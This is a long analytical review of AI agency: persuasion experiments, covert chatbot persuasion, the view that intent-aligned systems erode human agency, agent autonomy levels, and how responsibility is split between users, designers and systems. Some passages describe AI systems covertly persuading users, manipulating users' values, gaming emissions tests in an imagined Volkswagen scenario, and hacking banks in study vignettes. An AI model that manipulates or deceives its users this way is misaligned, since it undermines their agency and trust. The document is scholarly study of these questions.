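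The paper reserves "dangerous AI" for systems that combine high power-intelligence with relationships that might give them a reason to harm others, so it doesn't treat influence over other actors as dangerous by itself. Someone still has to decide which environments count as similar, a choice like the one about breadth.

### Can AI systems out-persuade people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

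Compared with the control group, the persuaders shifted opinion by these amounts:

| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 points |
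| AI models, over all three experiments | About 12.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were.

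The AI models' main advantage was speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was closely related to how much opinions changed, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

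The advantage might therefore be smaller in speech, where 294 words take about two minutes to say. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers the way a real campaigner might.

The fourth experiment measured actions instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

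Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

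### When nobody asked to be persuaded

People in such experiments have agreed to spend 14 minutes on a political discussion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot can do to people who are using it for other things. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then assigned people at random to one of three groups:

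- Some used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Some used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The rest also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

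This is partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and added an economic news story and suggested questions to create more. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

But the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this figure gives the effect on the people the arguments reached:

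> 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So rarity roughly halved the effect, and weak arguments reduced it by another factor of about five. The covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing the users it wanted to persuade.

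*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in everyday conversations, ChatGPT steered users successfully in 18.3 per cent of turns and tried but failed in 24.6 per cent, so about 43 per cent of attempts succeeded. However, a user who follows a suggestion might have done the same thing without it. Velez and colleagues could rule this out because they had a control group.

The two experiments measure different parts of the same ability. Hackenburg and colleagues show what a model can do once it has someone's attention, and Velez and colleagues show how hard it is to get that attention covertly. Anyone who claims that an AI system has influence over voters therefore needs to specify whether those voters have already agreed to talk to it.

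### When is one actor's gain another's loss?

In the shareholder example, one person can gain power only if another loses it, because the shares always add up to 1. In general, though, one person can gain agency without another losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. She becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover.

Domination always has a loser because it means having illegitimate power over somebody, but power to do things has a loser only sometimes, such as when two agents need the same land, money or computers. Payment often leaves both sides better off, and Bales suggests that trade might be cheaper and safer than force for an AI system that needed human work.

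Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, offers a test for less obvious conflicts. System A is adversarial to person B if A behaves as though it were maximising something that depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals, which are goals B has chosen on reflection, such as staying healthy. This can be true even if nobody intended the conflict. For example, a video service's software that maximises viewing time is adversarial to a woman if it keeps her up until two when she had resolved to sleep at eleven, but not if she had set the evening aside for films.

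An economist might object that she chose to keep watching, so she must have wanted to. Crook replies that if that were so, no one could act against their own interests unless forced, which is hard to believe. People regret such evenings, and some install software to block the site.

Crook also argues that these systems are hard to guard against because they don't look like agents. People recognise a growling dog as something with aims of its own and take care. A list of recommended videos has no body and never moves by itself, so people are less likely to be careful, even if the software behind the list is very good at reaching its goal.

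Crook's test compares a person's behaviour with goals she already has, so it would miss a system that changed those goals. If the service gradually persuaded the woman that sleep didn't matter, her late nights would no longer conflict with anything she wanted.

### Can a system that does what people want reduce their agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, think this is a general danger. Many safety researchers aim for AI systems that do what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues argue that such systems would still tend to reduce people's control over their future:

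1. A system that aims to satisfy people's intentions can do so by meeting them or by changing them into ones that are easier to meet.
2. Intentions are changeable, because they depend on people's surroundings, and AI systems are increasingly part of those surroundings.
3. Evolution hasn't given people a reliable defence, since they can feel in control when they are not.
4. Unless designers penalise the loss of human agency separately, a sufficiently powerful system will therefore tend to cause it, even if it never seeks power.

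They support this with simulations in which simple learning programs recommend actions to simulated people. Programs that could affect the people's values changed those values drastically, even when the programs' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

A small influence can do this if it always pushes the same way and its effects add up. The experiments with real people give mixed evidence on whether the effects add up. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks. The third of users with the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even strong effects mostly fade. However, neither experiment tested repeated open persuasion, and eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using an AI assistant.

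The argument also depends on how the system's success is measured. A recommender rewarded for months of viewing gains from changing its users' tastes, because users who come to prefer long, predictable series are easier to please. A coding agent rewarded for repairing one program has nothing to gain this way. The danger is greatest for systems that deal with the same people for a long time and are rewarded for what those people do later.

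Mitelut and colleagues want designers to protect human agency separately, because people's intention to stay in control can change like any other. This is a good reply to the objection that people intend to stay in control, so a system that took control away wouldn't be doing what they intend. But the remedy is awkward, because they think AI systems, and not people, must increasingly judge which actions preserve human agency. That would hand over one of the decisions that matter most to keeping control.

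They also suggest that a system that could predict someone's choices well enough (30 per cent accuracy is their example) might be said to pre-empt that person's agency. But predicting a choice is different from controlling it, and the engineer is no less free to order tea even if a colleague knows she will order coffee.

It is easier to test whether people lose abilities they used to have. Suppose an engineer repairs six programs a day by herself. After two years with a coding agent, she repairs twenty with it but only four without it. She now has more agency than before when the coding agent is available, but less when it isn't. Whether this is a loss overall depends partly on how easily she could replace the coding agent, and therefore on the alternatives in Hardt and colleagues' model.

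### What HumanAgencyBench measures

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how AI assistants treat the agency of their users, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They ran 3,000 tests on 25 language models, covering six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out |
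| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value instead of steering the user to a conventional one |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user |
| Encourage learning | Help a student think instead of giving the answer |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or personal adviser |

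Language models wrote the users' messages, and another model scored the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost points for each fault. In one test, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. A reply with guiding questions and a suggestion for a small experiment scored 10, while one that explained the answer scored 0.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

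The benchmark tests how assistants reply to a single message from an invented user. It doesn't test whether real users become more or less able to run their lives, which Sturgeon and colleagues suggest studying with randomised trials. Some of the standards are also debatable. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a sensible guess to a clarifying question, and someone may decide after careful thought that they want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and advise against treating the results as an objective measure of agency.

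Two of the behaviours require the assistant to push back against the user, so influencing someone doesn't necessarily reduce their agency. An assistant that corrects a user's false belief about a medicine changes what she does and makes her better able to protect her health.

### Whose capacity was used?

Suppose a payment service goes down and the engineer on duty can't find the fault. A coding agent finds it but can't access the servers, so it tells the engineer which change to undo. She undoes it, and the service comes back. Each used the other as a proxy, because she relied on the agent's knowledge and it relied on her access to the servers.

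Suppose an engineer and an AI agent together repair eight outages out of ten, and neither could have repaired any of the eight alone. Removing either one would have left all eight unrepaired, but crediting each with eight repairs gives a total of sixteen when there were only eight. The same double counting occurs if A and B are each credited with passing a proposal that needed both their votes.

Both figures of eight are correct, but they can't be added, because each measures what the engineer or the agent contributes when the other is present. If the engineer could have fixed three of the eight alone, the agent's contribution would fall to five and hers would stay at eight. An index such as Banzhaf's can divide the credit into shares that add up, but an equal split wouldn't show that each did half the work.

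Sharma and colleagues tried to divide credit more directly. They paired interior designers, asked each pair to choose a chair for a room over text chat, and recorded 83 conversations. Afterwards, each designer said which features of the chair they had influenced, which their partner had influenced and which they had settled together. Splitting the chair into features makes credit easier to divide, because one designer may have chosen the colour and the other the legs. But the designers answered separately, so both could claim the same feature.

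With advice, it also matters whether the adviser was aiming at the other person's action. A road sign changes where drivers go without having any goal. We can apply the causal test for goals by asking whether the agent would have given different advice if it had learned that the engineer would respond differently. If it learns that she ignores long messages and starts putting the fix in the first line, that is evidence that it is trying to get her to make the change, and that its influence over her is part of its agency. If it writes the same report whoever reads it, the repair may still depend on its knowledge, but there is much less reason to say that it acted through her.

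## How much of an AI system's agency belongs to its designers and users?

An engineer who repairs a payment service with a coding agent relies on many other people. One company trained the agent's language model, another may have chosen its tools, and her employer decided which files it can change. Their contributions are easiest to tell apart in a single job. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a calendar program, and the fault is a date function that returns the wrong month.

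| Step | User | Designer | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asks for the tests to pass | Trained the model to follow requests, and to refuse some | Works out what the request means |
| Choosing subgoals | May suggest where to look | Trained habits such as reproducing a fault first | Decides to find the function that returns the wrong month |
| Planning | May change the plan | Chose the available tools | Decides what to read and edit, and in what order |
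| Acting | May have to approve each edit | Built the harness that carries out the edits | Writes the edit |
| Checking | Wrote the tests, or has colleagues who did | Made the harness return the results | Runs the tests and reads the results |
| Stopping | Can interrupt | Made the loop end when the model stops asking for tools | Judges that the job is done |

People set the goal and the standard of success, while the system does most of the work in the middle of the job. The designers finished their work months before the repair, but that work shapes how the system chooses at every step.

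Designers shape an AI agent's choices much as teachers shape an engineer's, and nobody credits the teachers with each repair she makes. But designers have much more control over an agent than teachers have over a former pupil. They can later retrain the model or take away a tool, and every copy of the agent will behave differently.

### Goals that come from people

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the top row of the table matters most. An AI system can pursue a goal in ways nobody programmed in detail and set its own sub-goals, but the goals those sub-goals serve belong to people.

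Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggest a helpline. When the signs are unclear, it might overestimate the risk of self-harm. This is sensible because its designers wanted people to seek help and thought a false alarm better than a missed emergency. The software's workings alone don't explain why it is sensible.

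Popa still attributes minimal agency to such systems, using three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues. Popa reads these conditions more loosely than Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent's norms to come from within the agent.

A chess program that beats the woman who wrote it is a harder case. She gave it the goal of winning, and on Popa's view, sacrificing a bishop to expose her king would be only a sub-goal of that. But when she plays against the program, she wants it to lose, and it still plays to win, so its moves no longer depend on what she wants.

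Popa could reply that the relevant goal is the one she wrote into the design, which hasn't changed. The goal then depends partly on the program's history. If a chance copying error produced an identical program, it would play the same moves and win just as often. The two programs would have equal agency on a functional definition but not on Popa's view.

People's goals also come from outside, through evolution and upbringing. Popa replies that adults still pursue goals of their own, while an AI system's goals overlap with the interests of the people who built it. Evolution certainly differs from a designer in one respect, because it is not a person with intentions who can be held responsible.

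Humans also get goals from other people. A father may raise his daughter to run the family firm, and as an adult she may want only that. If we say the goal is hers because she could reconsider it, we are treating the ability to revise a goal as more important than the goal's origin. That ability comes in degrees, and she owes some of it to her upbringing too. The origin of a goal is therefore better evidence of who else should be held responsible for an action than of whether the system that acted has agency.

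### Three contributors to a fraud

*AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) divides agency among a user, a designer and an artefact. The "user" is whoever commissions the artefact, who may not be the person operating it. The paper's example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which American regulators uncovered in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. In ordinary driving, it turned the emissions controls off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

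In this case, the managers were the users, the engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. The managers wanted a car that would meet both the emissions standard and their performance targets. Johnson and Verdicchio give all three a part in what they call "triadic agency", because the fraud needed all of them. All three helped cause it, but only the people had intentions.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine a future in which Volkswagen has replaced the engineers with an AI system. The managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it invents the same trick. The AI system now does the designer's job, but Johnson and Verdicchio still hold only people responsible. In their view, investigators should ask whether the managers ordered a system that would solve problems regardless of the law, and whether the people who built it failed to ask how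 the company would use it. They argue that responsibility exists to make people behave better, so it should fall on those who can prevent harm.

This is a sensible way to investigate a fraud, but it is little help in judging how much agency the AI system has. Johnson and Verdicchio give an alarm clock as an example of a thing that has effects but no intentions. The chess program would belong in the same category, although it selects one move out of dozens because of where that move leads. If the programmer had instead taught a pupil who then beat her, Johnson and Verdicchio would credit the pupil with intentions.

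The difference between the pupil and the program therefore depends entirely on the claim that computation cannot amount to intention. Johnson and Verdicchio believe this but concede that they have no decisive evidence for it. Their scheme also leaves out evolution and the pupil's parents, because it covers only what people do with artefacts.

### Means that nobody foresaw

One could instead say that a system has agency of its own once it finds means its designers did not foresee. The imagined AI system at Volkswagen would qualify. So would the chess program, because it beat its programmer and so must have found moves the programmer did not foresee.

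A similar idea lies behind the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. As Popa explains it, a machine that learns depends more and more on its surroundings and less on its original program, until no programmer can control what it does. One of Matthias's examples is a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa answers that running around may have served the toy's purpose of entertaining, but it broke a safety norm the designers should have considered. That is a good reason to hold the makers responsible for inadequate testing, but it doesn't show that they chose the movement that hurt the child.

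Whether a designer foresaw what a system would do is a poor test of the system's agency. A program that plays random legal moves will constantly surprise its programmer without having any agency directed at winning. And if a programmer spots a winning move before her program plays it, the program has no less agency. The test is even less useful for people. Evolution foresees nothing, so every human action would count as using unforeseen means, and the test couldn't separate deliberate actions from reflexes such as sneezing.

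A better question is whether the system selected the means because they served the goal. The programmer's surprise is some evidence that it did, because it suggests that she didn't select them herself.

### Who did the adapting?

Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The test seems able to show how much of an AI system's agency belongs to its designers and users, but designers also complicate it. If heaters had always cooled rooms, manufacturers would have wired thermostats the other way round. A thermostat's behaviour therefore depends on what heaters do, but it is the manufacturer that adapts, not the thermostat.

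In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues make the answer depend on whether the system being tested includes the process that created it. A thermostat counts as an agent only when its designers are included. The researchers consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

In practice, the timing of a change can separate the designer's adaptation from the system's. Suppose that in one company's projects, the usual command for running tests instead releases the program to customers. A coding agent might avoid the command for any of these reasons:

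- The designers learned of the problem before releasing the agent and put a warning in its standing instructions.
- The user knew about it and mentioned it in the request.
- Nobody warned the agent, but it read the script behind the command and chose another way to run the tests.

The agent behaves the same way each time, but it discovered the problem for itself only in the last case. To test whether the agent can adapt on its own, experimenters must make the change after training and ensure that the user doesn't reveal it.

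Leaving the designers out of a causal model can also make a product look more like a decision-maker than it is. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits a real decision, their algorithm will label whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. For example, if the model omits the manufacturer's choice of wiring, the heater switching on or off may appear to be a decision.

The algorithm also makes mistakes when a person and a machine share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a robot helps a person and must infer her preferences from her actions. The algorithm assigns her decisions and the robot's to a single agent, which they acknowledge is wrong. A helpful coding agent is in a similar position to the robot, so the algorithm can't yet divide agency between the coding agent and its user.

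Designers can even build in an adaptation they meant to prevent. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, had earlier proposed with others a way to stop recommendation software from manipulating people's opinions. The software would aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. This fails if designers fit the model to records of past users, because a change in how people respond to recommendations will then change the records, the model, and the recommendations in turn. The software would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

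MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test depends on the extra variables Kenton and colleagues' diagrams include for how each part of a system works. The algorithm finds an agent in the example of the mouse and the cheese only with these variables, although the mouse is essentially the same without them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour in an ordinary causal diagram. But their score doesn't show who adapted the behaviour to the goal. A thermostat's switching fits its goal equally well whether the thermostat or its manufacturer is responsible.

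### Agency in parts

A system can have agency even if none of its parts does. To act toward a goal, it needs the goal itself, information about its situation, a way to plan and a way to carry out its plans. One person usually supplies all four, but they can also come from separate sources.

In the calendar repair, the goal comes from the user's request and the information from the project's files and test results. The language model plans the repair, and the harness carries it out. The request and the files aren't agents, and neither the model nor the harness could repair the program alone, but all these parts can repair it together.

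A chess program can plan without having a goal. A player studying a finished game can ask it for White's best move and then for Black's best reply, and it plans well for both without favoring either side. When someone cheats in a tournament by copying the program's moves, the cheat is the one who wants to win and who moves the pieces.

In other systems, some parts are themselves agents. When a company assigns a repair to an engineer, the company sets the goal, but the engineer plans the work and has goals of her own, such as getting home by six.

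An AI system meant only to plan for its user's goal may also serve a second goal. If an AI travel agent favours hotels that pay commission, its plans serve its designer's goal as well as the traveller's, and the traveller may not know about the designer's goal.

### The same model in different hands

Designers can build very different systems from the same model. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that a user asks for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The designer varies only the agent's level of autonomy, while its model, tools and environment stay the same.

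| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Directs the work and asks for searches, summaries and bits of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with advice | Comments on the plan and findings, and can pause the agent but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Supplies passwords and approves the format of the report |
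| 5 | Observer | Agent | Watches a log and can switch the agent off |

The agent has the same abilities at every level, but at level 1 it uses few of them without being asked. At level 5, the user can do little more than set the goal and stop the agent.

An agent's official level can overstate the user's role. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything, which would effectively make them observers. They also point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one click to do something risky may be about as dangerous as a level 5 agent.

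Under one proposal, an independent body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. To find that level, testers would first give the agent tasks with no help, then add more user involvement until it succeeded often enough. A developer who changed the agent's tools or surroundings would have to renew the certificate.

The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it asks for. If none of the test tasks involved a payment, an agent designed to seek approval before every payment would pass without help and so count as level 5.

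The latest edition of the AI Agent Index shows the choices designers have made in their products. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a web browser or computer screen, and 13 automated business tasks. Nearly all used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which means many of the differences between the agents must come from the layers that other designers added to those models.

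| What the developers' documents describe | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Coding tools that ask before sensitive steps such as file edits and commands | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying | 4 |
| A way for the user to watch critical actions live | 5 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation but no way to stop it | 4 |
| A choice of models from different suppliers | 9 |

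ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze agents both use OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Agent works on websites from a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Staufer and colleagues place it between autonomy levels 2 and 4. Breeze agents work mainly with a business's own records and tools. They operate at levels 1 to 3 while the business is setting them up, and at level 5 once they are running, because a change in a customer's record can then start them with nobody watching. HubSpot requires approval by default, but a business can turn this off for agents that start automatically.

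Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, operates at levels 4 and 5. After the user makes a request, it carries on without stopping for approval.

Several organisations may share the role of designer in these products. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent. For a Breeze agent, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot builds the system around it, and the business using the agent decides what it should do and when. If the agent sends a customer the wrong bill, HubSpot and the business may each know too little to say who caused the mistake, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model.

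An agent's tools and permissions affect what it can do, so testing the model alone won't show how much of the agent's agency belongs to its designers and users. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 of the indexed agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

These counts come from public documents, not experiments, so an agent may have a stop button that the documents don't mention. Developers may also have changed their products since the end of 2025.

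### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports five experiments on how people divide responsibility between AI systems and humans. Nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States read short stories in which someone hacks bank accounts. They rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

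The stories differed in who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. These are the average ratings for causing the loss:

| Story | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses goal and means, AI hacks | 82 | 62 |
| Human chooses goal, AI chooses means and hacks | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses goal and means, and hacks | 48 | 78 |
| AI chooses goal and means, human hacks | 84 | 56 |
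| AI chooses goal, human chooses means and hacks | 93 | 27 |

When the AI system did the hacking, participants rated it as more of a cause if it had also chosen the means. Choosing the goal as well made no significant difference. Popa's emphasis on who sets the goal doesn't match how these participants judged causes, though Popa is arguing about what agency is, not about what most people think.

The researchers suggest that autonomy explains much of the pattern, but the stories also differed in who meant to do wrong. A user who orders an AI system to hack banks is a criminal, while one who asks it to make money may be innocent. The 48 points given to the human in the third story are odd either way, because that person chose neither the goal nor the means.

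People also judged humans more severely than AI systems for the same act. A human who received an order to make money and decided to hack banks scored 93, compared with 80 for an AI system that did the same. The researchers think this may be because people see humans as freer to disobey.

In another experiment, the story also included the AI system's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference between the two kinds of negligence. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI system's.

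The last experiment divided the AI system into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causing the loss, the model 69 and the user 25. The user had scored 51 in the earlier version, which had the same innocent instruction but a single AI system, so the rating halved only because the story described the system as two parts.

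## How can the agency of a person and an AI system be compared?

Comparisons between people and AI systems can depend on the description as much as the ratings in the bank-hacking stories did. An engineer may do better than a coding agent when both have a week, but worse when both have an hour. A fair comparison requires deciding which features of agency matter and then measuring the person and the AI system under the same conditions.

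### Five lists of dimensions

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung) describes a system by its agency profile, which is its position on five dimensions. Chai and Railton use seven dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel four, and MacDermott and colleagues eight. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a program's agency. The table groups these dimensions and characteristics roughly by subject, and a few belong in more than one row.

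| Subject | Dung | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Coherence |
| Choosing and planning | Planning | Expectation, decision-making, planning | Goal complexity | Long-term planning | |
| Acting without help | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Underspecification, directness of impact | |
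| Affecting the world | Efficacy | | Efficacy | Directness of impact | Influence |
| Learning and adapting | Part of autonomy | Learning | | | Speed, effectiveness, robustness and retargetability of adaptation |
| Range of tasks or options | | | Generality | | Degrees of freedom, retargetability |
| Knowledge and reasons | Intentionality | Representation | | | |
| Staying in existence | | | | | Self-preservation |

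Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Retargetability is how well it can take on new goals, and coherence is how consistently its different decisions serve the same goal. For Dung, intentionality requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

All five lists include the pursuit of goals in some form. Dung treats it as the basis of the other dimensions. A robot that chose every movement at random could start moving by itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent because it would not be pursuing a goal.

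Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the range of tasks as a separate dimension, and they don't include one for learning. Chai and Railton don't include one for effects on the world, so a system could score highly on all seven of their dimensions while changing very little. MacDermott and colleagues leave out autonomy. They include self-preservation because an agent that doesn't last can't pursue a long-term goal, though they note that satellite navigation pursues goals without a drive to preserve itself. Chan and colleagues say their list applies only to algorithmic systems and doesn't define agency in people.

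Dimensions in the same row can also give the same agent different scores. Dung's efficacy covers only what a system does without going through anyone else, so a manager who works entirely through her staff would score low on it, but she could score very high on influence as MacDermott and colleagues use the word. Influence is the better choice for anyone who wants to count an engineer's phone call to a colleague as part of her agency.

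Dung argues that any of the five dimensions except goal-directedness can be high while the others are low. Chai and Railton's dimensions are more closely connected, because expectation combines representation with goal-directedness, and autonomy is the ability to use the other six capacities independently. A system that represents its surroundings badly will therefore score lower on at least two of them.

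*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups existing tests under another five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. With so many lists in use, saying that one system has a "higher agency profile" than another means little without naming the list.

### When one profile ranks above another

According to Dung, system A has more agency than system B if A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Economists call this dominance. The reason it works is simple. If w is the weight of a dimension and a and b are the two systems' scores on it, the difference between their weighted totals is

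> Σ w × (a − b)

When A dominates B, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A ranks above B for any positive weights.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on levels from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
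| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dominance ranks three of the six possible pairs. Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. Dominance can't rank the car against Claude because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

Dominance becomes rarer as more dimensions are compared. If scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two dimensions, 1 in 8 with four and 1 in 128 with eight. In practice, systems that score high on one dimension tend to score high on others, so dominance is more common than these figures, but a person and an AI system are about the least likely pair to show it.

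When neither dominates, the weights decide. Suppose a person scores 9 for breadth and 3 for speed, and an AI agent scores 5 and 9. (These scores are invented.)

| Weight on breadth | Weight on speed | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

The person wins whenever breadth gets more than 60 per cent of the weight.

Giving every dimension the same weight is still a choice of weights. Four of MacDermott and colleagues' eight dimensions are about adaptation, so equal weights would make adaptation half of the total. The score for a single dimension can also include weights that are easy to miss. Lassiter and Bent describe a "Tool Dexterity Index" that gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool and subtracts 1 point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. Misusing a tool therefore counts the same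 as ignoring a better one twice, which would make little sense if the misuse deleted files.

The choice of scales can also determine the result. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* rates five systems on how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. From lowest to highest, they are a thermostat, a language model, a driverless car, a robotic gripper and a human, and each rates at least as high on every scale as those below it. But the paper uses human abilities to illustrate the highest level of each scale, so no machine could have ranked above a person.

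### Why levels cannot be averaged

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. For generality, level 1 is mastery of one task, level 2 is mastery of a group of related tasks, and level 3 is success in several different domains. The definitions don't establish that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the levels, which gives 3.5 for the driverless car and 3.25 for Claude, is therefore not a reliable way to compare them.

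If we renumber the generality levels as 0, 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9, their order and the systems they describe don't change. But Claude's average rises to 3.75 while the car's stays at 3.5, so the ranking reverses. Renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on that order.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy levels combine two scales, one for how much a system can change its environment and one for whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" by people. A system with limited effects in the physical world gets the same level as one with intermediate effects through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that these weightings may need adjusting. The categories also fit a coding agent badly. If it deletes a customer's records from a live server, the records are not simulated, it touches no physical object, and it does not act through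 a person.

The invented scores for breadth and speed have a similar problem. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one point of breadth is worth two and a third points of speed, and nobody can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing what a point of each represents. It is easier to judge a trade-off between measured quantities, such as how many more repairs a company would want in exchange for waiting another hour.

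### A procedure

Measured quantities are comparable only if both sides worked under known conditions. Someone who wants to compare a person with an AI system can set these conditions in the following order:

1. Fix the frame, by saying what belongs to each side and for how long the comparison runs.
2. Name the goal and what counts as reaching it.
3. Choose the activities and their weights before seeing any results.
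4. State which actions each side is permitted to take, and check which ones are possible.
5. Set a budget of time and money.
6. List the tools and the help from other people that each side may use.
7. Give both sides the same instructions and have the same judges score the results, without telling them who did the work.

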